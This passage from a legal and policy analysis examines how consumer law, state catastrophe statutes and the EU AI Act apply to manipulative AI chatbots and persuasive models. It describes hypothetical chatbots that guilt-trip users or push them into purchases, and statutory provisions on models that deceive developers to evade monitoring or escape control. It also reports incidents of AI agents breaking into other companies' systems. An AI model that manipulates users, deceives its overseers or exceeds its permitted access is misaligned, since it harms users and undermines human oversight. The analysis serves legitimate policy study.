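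The request for marketing materials suggests how a security incident could become a consumer case. If a company told customers its models were safe when it knew otherwise, the FTC can treat that assurance as deceptive without deciding how dangerous the models are. A company that promised less would be harder to sue on that theory.

The FTC can also investigate without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices, how they handle data and how they make money. This power is useful in the companion case because the company holds the important evidence, which is its experiments on goodbye messages and the measures it used to choose between them.

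State attorneys general enforce their own statutes, some of which are broader than federal law. Before 1980 the FTC also considered whether a practice offended public policy or was unethical or oppressive, and courts in some states, including Illinois, still do. An Illinois judge could therefore consider that a goodbye message preys on loneliness, while a federal judge would focus on the injury. The eight suits that attorneys general announced against OpenAI in October 2026 will test how far state law applies to chatbots.

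The most ambitious attempt is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

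California's unfair competition law is a natural choice for a suit to halt the frontier AI industry, because it covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Organisations can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that they diverted resources to counter the practice, though that is a small injury to justify halting an industry. The judge would also have to act on a prediction about future models, whereas consumer cases usually concern something a company has already done. If the suit succeeded, consumer law would reach almost every AI risk, but the court is more likely to rule on the limits of that law.

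Suits over product design are closer to courts' usual work. The plaintiff claims that a company designed its product carelessly and that the design, not just something a user read or heard, caused an injury. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about Character.AI's design to proceed in a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide after conversations on the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

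In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. In the same week, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, in a case about child safety.

Small harms spread across many people are easier to penalize through a case like New Mexico's than through one like the Los Angeles case. The woman in Los Angeles had to show serious harm to herself and connect it to the platforms, which someone who loses an occasional hour to a chatbot could not do. In New Mexico the state sued, and the penalty grew with the number of violations, so a company with many users could owe a great deal even if the harm to most of them was minor.

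Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a section on the manipulation of human behaviour. It bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and companies first get 60 days to fix a violation. The ban is much narrower than the EU AI Act's rule on manipulative techniques. It applies to none of the four test cases, because selling a bad alarm, prolonging a chat and arguing about rent control don't encourage violence or crime. It probably also wouldn't cover an AI companion that came to encourage self-harm because its developer had rewarded it for agreeing with users, since the developer didn't intend that result.

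### The four cases under the two tests

The sales case is the easiest. Under the 1983 letter, a seller implies that a product is fit for its purpose just by offering it for sale. Selling an alarm that barely works is therefore deceptive, even if the chatbot is polite. The man has lost money, and other customers presumably have too.

The result changes if the alarm works well, because nothing the chatbot implied was false. The complaint is then only that it used the man's fear to hurry him. Philosophers would still call that manipulation, but consumer law deals with frightening sales talk much less well than with bad alarms. The FTC would have to show that he bought something he didn't want under pressure close to coercion, and he could have closed the window at any time.

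In the companion case, a message that the chatbot will be lonely is a claim about a product, and it affects how long people use the app. The FTC could call the claim deceptive if ordinary members of the app's intended audience believe it. If they take it as fiction, the FTC would have to argue unfairness instead.

An unfairness claim could rely on the dance studio case, in which salesmen also worked on customers' emotions and would not let them go. But the salesmen kept customers in a room, while a companion app can only make leaving unpleasant. This difference matters least for users who are already dependent, because they find it hardest to leave. They are also the most likely to suffer health harms, which the FTC can count. The best unfairness claim would therefore focus on the dependent minority, probably using the time other users lost as supporting evidence. A ruling for that minority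 could still protect everyone, since the company would have to change the messages for all its users.

The tilted assistant is the case the FTC's proposal seems to fit, if the theory survives in court. Detecting the tilt may be harder than proving that it is illegal. An outsider who noticed that answers on rent control leaned one way could not easily tell whether the cause was a secret instruction or a habit the model picked up from its training data, and only the instruction would be deceptive under the proposal. The FTC can demand internal documents, but it needs some reason to start looking. The unfairness standard offers little help. Sayyed regards answers that users find ideologically disagreeable as closer to the subjective harms that the FTC excludes than to a substantial injury.

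The FTC can do almost nothing in the campaign case. The agents sell voters nothing, and the FTC Act mainly covers for-profit businesses, which political committees are not. The FTC has generally kept away from non-commercial speech (TechFreedom, 2026), and it limited its policy on advertisements disguised as other content to commercial speech (FTC, 2016). A texting firm that lied to campaigns about how well its agents worked would violate Section 5, but the victims would be the campaigns. If the same agents misled a voter about a candidate, the voter would have to turn to election law or defamation law.

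### How much consumer law can do

Officials can already use consumer law against any company that sells an AI product, without waiting for legislators to agree on what a frontier model is or where persuasion becomes manipulation. An official suing over the alarm needs evidence of what the chatbot did, but doesn't need to estimate how persuasive future models will be. Officials can also act before people are hurt, because the tests for deception and unfairness both cover practices that are *likely* to mislead or injure.

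In practice, though, enforcement comes late. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a week of starting its release, and an election is over before an agency can finish reading a campaign's documents. The law affects such short-lived conduct only if companies expect penalties for it later.

Companies often have little reason to avoid a first violation, because the FTC usually responds with an order to stop. The agency can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks a final order or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. The statute caps these at $10,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have raised the cap above $50,000. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency can no longer go straight to court under its main injunction power to recover consumers' money.

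The case-by-case method also limits an order's effect on other companies. If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other firms that knowingly do the same thing. But that power doesn't extend to consent orders, in which a company agrees to terms without a ruling, and many cases end that way. A general rule for all developers would require the slow procedure that Congress prescribed for FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC could issue a policy statement more quickly, but it wouldn't be binding.

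State penalties can be heavier, as they were for Meta in New Mexico. Colorado's new AI law allows up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected user as a separate violation, a company that did even a small harm to each of a million people would face a large penalty. This would come closer than anything in Section 5 to making companies pay for small harms to many people.

Priorities also change with the government. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and in December 2025 it set the order aside. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* links the reversal to the Trump administration's AI policy. According to EPIC, the FTC urged companies for years to remove bias from their algorithms. Under the new proposal, removing bias could be deceptive if the company doesn't disclose it. A future commission could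 use the same theory of hidden steering against developers whose models lean the other way.

State enforcement makes consumer law less dependent on who runs the FTC. Some attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and some opposed the FTC's proposal in July. Only Arizona's did both, but together they represent 27 states and the District of Columbia. A developer that satisfies one federal administration therefore still has to worry about the attorneys general of states such as Arizona and Massachusetts.

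## Deaths, dollars and single incidents in the catastrophe statutes

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces both a catastrophe statute and consumer law. According to premise 4 of the argument for a gap, the catastrophe statutes cover only sudden physical or financial disasters. Whether that is true depends on their definition of "catastrophic risk", which is nearly identical in all three states.

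### The definition, clause by clause

The enacted text of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will "materially contribute" to a certain kind of harm. The harm has to pass three tests:

1. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion.
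2. The harm arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording before the three tests is fairly broad. A risk counts even if no one has been harmed yet, and the model need only contribute to the harm. Deployment includes making a model available to third parties, so a developer isn't exempt just because another company ran the chatbot.

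The size test is stricter. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value doesn't count. Public trust and fair elections probably aren't property. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a fraud statute protecting property did not cover citizens' intangible right to honest government. The catastrophe statute doesn't define "serious injury", but it uses "bodily injury" in another definition and "serious physical injury" in a reporting rule, so a lawyer could argue that the unqualified term includes severe psychological harm.

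The statute also does not define "incident". Insurers have disputed the meaning of a similar word, "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a court held that the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence under one policy's definition, while a jury found two under other policies. If a court looked for a common cause, one faulty update to a model might count as one incident, however many people it harmed.

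The bill's history suggests the opposite. In July 2025, the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Months of manipulation could easily be a scheme or a course of conduct. Legislators had removed "scheme, or course of conduct" by September, and a court would probably infer that they meant to exclude harm that builds up over many events. They also narrowed the bill by replacing "limited human intervention" with no meaningful human oversight, but broadened it by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or injuries to 50.

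Finally, the statute excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion helps anyone who persuades with public facts, such as the developer of the tilted assistant. A critic could reply that the harm comes from how the assistant selects the facts, not from the facts themselves.

### The duties that depend on it

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy the three tests, with the same numbers, listed conduct and exclusions. The states differ more in what they require of developers.

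| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

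In all three states, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes these duties as organised around catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors check whether the developer has met them, but an auditor who came across an addictive companion or a politically slanted assistant would have no duty to report it.

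The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is almost as narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and death or bodily injury when someone steals or tampers with a model or when a developer loses control of one. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That last provision doesn't apply to a model that deceives users, even if it deceives millions of them and its developer knows.

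A few duties don't depend on the definition. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning would belong there. But the developer doesn't have to test how persuasive the model is, or show that anyone obeys the restrictions.

### The four cases under the definition

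| Case | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Only with millions of buyers | Not if the sales are separate | Perhaps theft by false pretense |
| Companion | Possibly, across all users | No | No |
| Tilted assistant | No | Doubtful | No |
| Campaign | No | Doubtful | No |

The man with the bad alarm has lost a few hundred dollars. If the alarm costs $400, more than 2.5 million people would have to buy one, and get nothing of value, before losses passed $1 billion. They would also buy them in separate conversations on different days.

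The companion case comes closest to meeting the size test. Among millions of users, more than 50 might come to serious harm, especially if psychological injury counts. But each would have a different history with the app, so it is hard to call the harm one incident. Guilt-tripping people who say goodbye isn't on the list of conduct either. Users can still close the app, which weakens the argument that a chatbot trying to prolong a conversation is evading its user's control.

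The tilted assistant fails the incident test even though it stems from a single decision, because the incident has to involve the model doing something on the list, and presenting true facts in a one-sided order is not a crime. The campaign case fails for the same reason. Its agents may well also have meaningful human oversight, since they work from material that the campaign has approved. Neither case destroys property or injures anyone directly. A disastrous decision later made by a government elected with the agents' help would be too remote to count as a foreseeable result of the texts.

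### Five dollars from each of 300 million people

Suppose a shopping assistant built on a frontier model manipulates 300 million users into paying $5 each for a useless extra. Their losses total $1.5 billion, well above the financial threshold.

Money is property, so the loss can count, but whether it is large enough depends on the value of what people received. If the extra they bought for $5 is worth $2 to them, each has lost only $3, and the total loss falls to $900 million. If the assistant instead wastes an hour that each user values at $5, no one has lost property.

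The incident test is harder to pass. No single sale costs anyone more than $5, so the losses exceed $1 billion only if a court combines more than 200 million sales into one incident. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" makes that unlikely. The conduct test depends on what the assistant wrote. If it used guilt or false urgency but did not lie, it did nothing on the list.

A cyberattack that took $5 from each of the same 300 million people's accounts in one night would probably pass all three tests, although each victim would lose the same amount. The size of the loss can't explain the difference. There are other reasons to treat the attack as worse, since the victims would have no chance to refuse and the attacker might be able to take much more next time.

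Consumer law is better suited to the shopping assistant, since the FTC can add up small injuries and does not have to trace them to a single incident. Each catastrophe statute provides that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer could not defend against a consumer suit by showing that the harm was too small or too gradual to be catastrophic.

### The opening for theft by false pretense

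The list of conduct does include one kind of deception, theft by false pretenses. In California, a person commits this crime when they knowingly make a false statement to defraud someone, who then relies on it and hands over property. If the shopping assistant lied about what the $5 would buy, its conduct might fit.

The statute treats the model as if it were human, so nobody has to decide whether software can be guilty of a crime. But whether a false claim is theft or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker knew, so a court would need some way to decide whether the assistant knew that its claim was false. The court might learn from logs, for example, that the assistant had read a test report on the product and then told customers the opposite.

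The conduct must also have no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Most chatbots would meet this condition if oversight requires a person to review conversations as they happen, because nobody can read 300 million chats. If a company's setting the rules and being able to switch the chatbot off counts as oversight, almost none would.

On the second reading, the worst sellers could fall outside the statute, because a retailer who writes a script of lies and watches the sales figures is supervising the scheme. The statute would still cover a model that was told only to raise revenue and started lying without anyone noticing. This makes some sense for a law about models acting on their own, since prosecutors can already charge a human who runs a scam, but less if the aim is to limit what dishonest sellers can do with a persuasive model.

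Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois definition includes fraud, but the statute doesn't use the word. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which restates the definition as signed, lists theft among the crimes but not fraud. The difference matters because some frauds, such as lying to a voter about a candidate, take nothing from the person deceived that the law of theft protects.

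Even on the most generous reading, the opening covers only property that people hand over because of lies. Of the four test cases, only the sales case could fit, and only on an enormous scale. The statute would require the developer to plan for the risk and report the harm if it occurred, but it would not forbid the lies. In California, a developer that failed to report $1.5 billion in losses would face a maximum penalty of $1 million, less than 0.1% of the losses.

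### The case for a narrow threshold

Legislators chose the narrow definition deliberately. According to the July analysis, under the high threshold "only the most dire situations are captured". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had made a similar case for SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its analysis, the committee described "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect as rules that prohibit the use of powerful models only when they pose unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

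After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better proposal. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. They applied this idea to weapons, hacking and loss of control. For example, a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might explain how to make a new one.

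Companies could also test for these dangers, so legislators could build on tests that developers already ran. The July analysis quotes Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, cited the working group's view that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between March and June 2025. For persuasion, by contrast, OpenAI had just stopped testing before release.

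Companies that face penalties care about clear scope. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to the whistleblower provision in SB 53, which protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They called its terms inherently subjective and asked for a bright line. They would presumably have objected much more strongly to a duty to assess harm to public debate.

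Political pressure also favoured a short list of harms. According to a second analysis of *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from September 2025, legislators answered the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing several definitions. Anthropic supported the resulting bill and wrote that it would formalise practices that many frontier developers already followed. New York's legislators made similar concessions, dropping audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

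Supporters can add that a catastrophe statute is not defective for leaving out manipulation, because other laws deal with other harms. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* describes SB 315 as part of a larger AI protection package. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed two laws in the same period, one amending the rules on frontier models and the other expanding the attorney general's powers against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

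The argument from politics is the easiest to verify, but it shows only what legislators could pass at the time. Illinois, for example, adopted annual audits in 2026, after California and New York had dropped them. The argument from other laws is convincing for the sales case, less so for the companion case, and weak for the campaign case, because the voters aren't consumers.

### The case that legislators chose what is easy to count

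Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. A critic can argue that legislators left these out because they are harder to count, not because they are less serious. Deaths and dollar losses can be counted, so legislators could set thresholds for them in the bill.

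The best evidence for this criticism comes from the committee that supported the bill. Its September analysis defends a definition that covers neither propaganda nor persuasion, although its discussion of risks begins with them a few pages earlier. There the committee warns that large parts of the population could become highly susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors", and mentions flattering chatbots and the secret experiment on Reddit. It adds that large-scale exploitation of this kind could undermine democratic institutions.

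The committee chose the listed capabilities because each had previously required expert knowledge. That reason now applies to persuasion too, since frontier models persuaded people better than champion debaters did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A legislator who followed the committee's reasoning in 2026 would have to consider adding persuasion to the list or explain why experts' other skills matter more.

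Leaving a risk out of a statute can also limit what anyone learns about it. A developer that has to assess the danger of biological weapons must run tests or find other evidence, and then publish a summary. If it doesn't have to assess persuasion, it may never collect the data that would show whether persuasion is dangerous. The statute gives OpenAI, for example, no reason to resume its persuasion tests. Legislators may later cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act.

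The difficulty of measurement is therefore a weak defence of the narrow definition. Researchers can already measure how far a model moves opinions in 15 minutes, and their estimates of biological danger are also indirect, since no test involves a novice actually releasing a virus. But almost everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad, while a 13-point change of opinion might be harmful, harmless or an improvement, and nobody can tell which from a test score. This is a better reason for caution than the difficulty of measurement, although it is a stronger argument against penalties than against a duty to run tests and publish the results.

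Other critics think the statute is too weak even for the disasters it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". If so, a broader definition would extend weak duties to more harms. But it would still produce information, which is the thing most obviously lacking in the case of persuasion.

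California's procedure for updating the law is unlikely to fix the omission. The Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The annual reports in New York and Illinois can recommend any change to their states' laws, but New York's first report is not due until January 2028 and Illinois's not until January 2029.

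### Two possible amendments

Legislators could delete the words "arising from a single incident". The $5 example would then have a good chance of qualifying if the assistant lied and had no meaningful oversight. The companion, the tilted assistant and the campaign would still fall outside, because nothing they do is on the list of conduct.

Deleting the single-incident rule would also make the law cover a lot of ordinary crime. If unattended AI agents committed 250,000 thefts of $5,000 each over several years, the total would be $1.25 billion, but each theft would have its own victim and police file. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a law on transport catastrophes without a single-incident rule would cover any large carmaker, and officials could no longer use it to pick out exceptional dangers. Similarly, whether a widely used frontier model met the threshold would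 depend mostly on how many people used it.

Reporting deadlines would also be a problem. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the developer has enough facts to believe that one has occurred. Under a cumulative total, the incident would occur on the day of the fifty-first serious injury, which the developer might identify only years later. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would work better, because someone would have to show what connected the injuries.

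The other amendment would add harm to democratic processes as a separate category, with its own threshold because lost votes can't count toward $1 billion in property damage. One option, covering any model that materially changes the result of an election, would include the campaign's agents. It would also include an assistant that changes 2,501 votes by accurately explaining a ballot measure, translating the ballot for new citizens or reminding tenants to vote. The rule would apply most often in close elections, where almost anything can decide the result.

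Another option is to forbid "substantial interference" with democracy and let courts work out the meaning. Congress left courts a similar task after *McNally*, when it extended the fraud laws to schemes that deprive people of "the intangible right of honest services". Judges disagreed about what that covered for two decades, until the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) so that it would not be unconstitutionally vague. Enforcement would also be awkward, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the catastrophe statutes, and in all three states voters elect the attorney general. An attorney general running for re-election could end up deciding whether an opponent's chatbot had damaged democracy.

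A narrower category could list particular acts, such as giving voters the wrong election date or impersonating a candidate. Hardly anyone would defend these acts, and companies could test for them before release. But the list would not cover the tilted assistant or a campaign whose agents argue honestly, because both persuade people with true statements.

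## Systemic risk in European law and company frameworks

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, addresses manipulation by banning some manipulative AI systems and by requiring the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These include some risks to society that would not kill anyone. The ban covers finished products, such as a retailer's chatbot, and the systemic-risk duties cover the models inside them.

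### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 contains the ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A company breaks it by selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
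3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* infers that the Act's ban on manipulative AI is meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But a company can interfere with that ability without breaking the ban, as long as no significant harm is likely. The ban also doesn't cover changing someone's beliefs unless this changes a decision they make.

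A second rule in Article 5, as EPR summarises it, bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. The list does not include loneliness or fear after a burglary.

Whether the Act covers gradual influence depends mostly on what counts as significant harm. Its preamble includes harms "that may be accumulated over time" and doesn't require the company to have intended any harm (European Commission, *Recital 29*). If a companion app keeps someone talking for an extra 20 minutes a day, that person loses 365 hours over three years. An official could consider that total significant even if no single day's loss was. However, the preamble mainly mentions damage to health and finances, so the official would probably have to connect the lost hours to something like depression or debt.

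Adding up harm across people is harder. If the shopping assistant in the earlier example costs 300 million people $5 each, a regulator could argue that the group has lost $1.5 billion. The company would reply that a group can't suffer significant harm if none of its members has. The preamble refers to harm to groups but doesn't settle whether tiny losses to many people count as significant harm.

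In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the bans. They place lawful persuasion outside the ban. Privacy World (2025) reports that they require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm, so a regulator can act before the harm happens. The guidelines also treat dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users, such as a hidden cancel button) as manipulative when they are likely to cause significant harm. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

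A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is far more than the American catastrophe statutes allow. But the Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision of the bans "highly fragmented and decentralized", since national authorities are responsible for much of it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact points they were supposed to set up by August 2025.

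### A definition without deaths or dollars

The second route starts from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer through companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

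| | American catastrophe statutes | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Significant impact", with no number |
| Single incident | Required | Not required |
| What can suffer harm | People's lives and health, and property | Also fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Number of users | Relevant only if it raises the count of injuries or losses | Reach can itself make the impact significant |

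The EU definition could therefore cover an effect that grows slowly and does no measurable damage to any one person. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models could be an obstacle. Extra training can make a model much more persuasive, and someone could give that training to a much smaller model. A frontier developer could therefore argue that persuasion is a risk of chatbots in general. But models also become more persuasive when they are trained with more computing power, and the most capable models are usually the ones with hundreds of millions of users.

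Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't list the risks or describe an adequate evaluation.

### What the Code of Practice asks of a developer

Independent experts filled in these details in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

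Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as a model enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at whole populations or at a few powerful decision-makers. This can happen through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and includes damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as a possible result.

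This definition is broader than Article 5 because it covers distorted beliefs that nobody acts on and has no separate test of significant harm to a person. The words "strategic" and "distortion" limit it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o distorted some users' beliefs, but nobody had planned that, so the distortion was probably not strategic. It is also hard to call an accurate argument a distortion, although the definition lists persuasion separately from deception.

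In outline, a developer preparing to release a model first writes risk scenarios, such as a political group running thousands of agents before an election. It then gathers outside evidence, such as published experiments or surveys of vulnerable groups, and tests the model with the best available methods. Normally it must also let qualified outsiders test the model. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, a report with the results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It continues to monitor the risk after release.

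To decide what risk is acceptable, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The Code allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four compulsory risks. Manipulation is one of these, so a signatory can't avoid setting tiers for it by pointing out that it is hard to measure.

Signatories were still working on the early steps in 2026. At the third meeting of their taskforce with the Commission, they discussed how to define realistic scenarios of manipulation, with chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as examples (CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). At the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about real use could complement pre-release tests (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce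 discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

The AI Office also wants its own tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help, in which one of six lots covers harmful manipulation. The tender notice, which lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija* reproduces, calls for risk scenarios with corresponding thresholds, and for evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tests private would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. The thresholds might matter more, because the Commission could compare them with each company's own.

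### The dispute over democracy and fundamental rights

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the compulsory risks, and its entry on persuasion and manipulation mentioned election interference, loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge. The third draft, from March 2025, only required developers to consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a code could not make optional what the law required.

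The final text is a compromise. Developers must work from five general types of risk, which include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Under these headings, the Code gives examples such as public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. But as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the four specified risks are the only ones developers must always assess, and they identify any others themselves.

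The critics have a strong textual argument, because Article 3(65) of the Act lists fundamental rights alongside public safety without ranking them. A defender of the compromise can reply that most discrimination occurs in particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and that the Act has separate rules for those uses. That reply is weaker for slow changes in what people believe, which can come from the general assistant itself.

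In its comment, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomes the mention of democratic processes under harmful manipulation but calls the language too abstract to act on. It proposes naming concrete threats to elections, including personalised political advertisements, fake voice calls that discourage people from voting and fabricated election content. Developers could test for these more easily than for "strategic distortion". However, such a list would focus them on election campaigns and obvious fakes. The loss of trust and homogenisation of knowledge named in the first draft can happen without any fakes, and the final definition mentions neither.

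### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients, with one set of questions about safety and another about copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme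 cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The spokesman was responding to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Such incidents have dominated enforcement so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk adds that the Act's Advisory Forum met that month and discussed AI companions, a subject closer to manipulation, as a possible topic for its advice.

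Starting with hacking makes sense because an intrusion has a date, a victim and usually some logs. But this choice also shows that removing the single-incident rule from a definition doesn't make officials look for harm without incidents. A gradual change in opinion produces no event that would prompt the Commission to send a letter.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly criticised the EU for learning about one of the OpenAI incidents from a company blog post. There are now channels for whistleblowers and for public complaints, which could be particularly useful for manipulation because an employee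 might know about a hidden bias in a model that no user could detect.

### How the companies treat manipulation

OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion twice. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had four levels of persuasion risk, and the highest was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI published a rating of GPT-4o's written persuasion, which just reached the second level, "medium".

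In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported. It had decided to track only risks of severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk also had to be measurable, and the harm had to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

Etzioni called this a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive, and that criticism looks stronger now that models have beaten champion debaters. But OpenAI's main reason was that the resulting harm would not be severe enough, and evidence of persuasive ability doesn't refute that. A better objection is that some of the harm can't be remedied, because a country can't easily rerun an election even if people change their minds back a month later.

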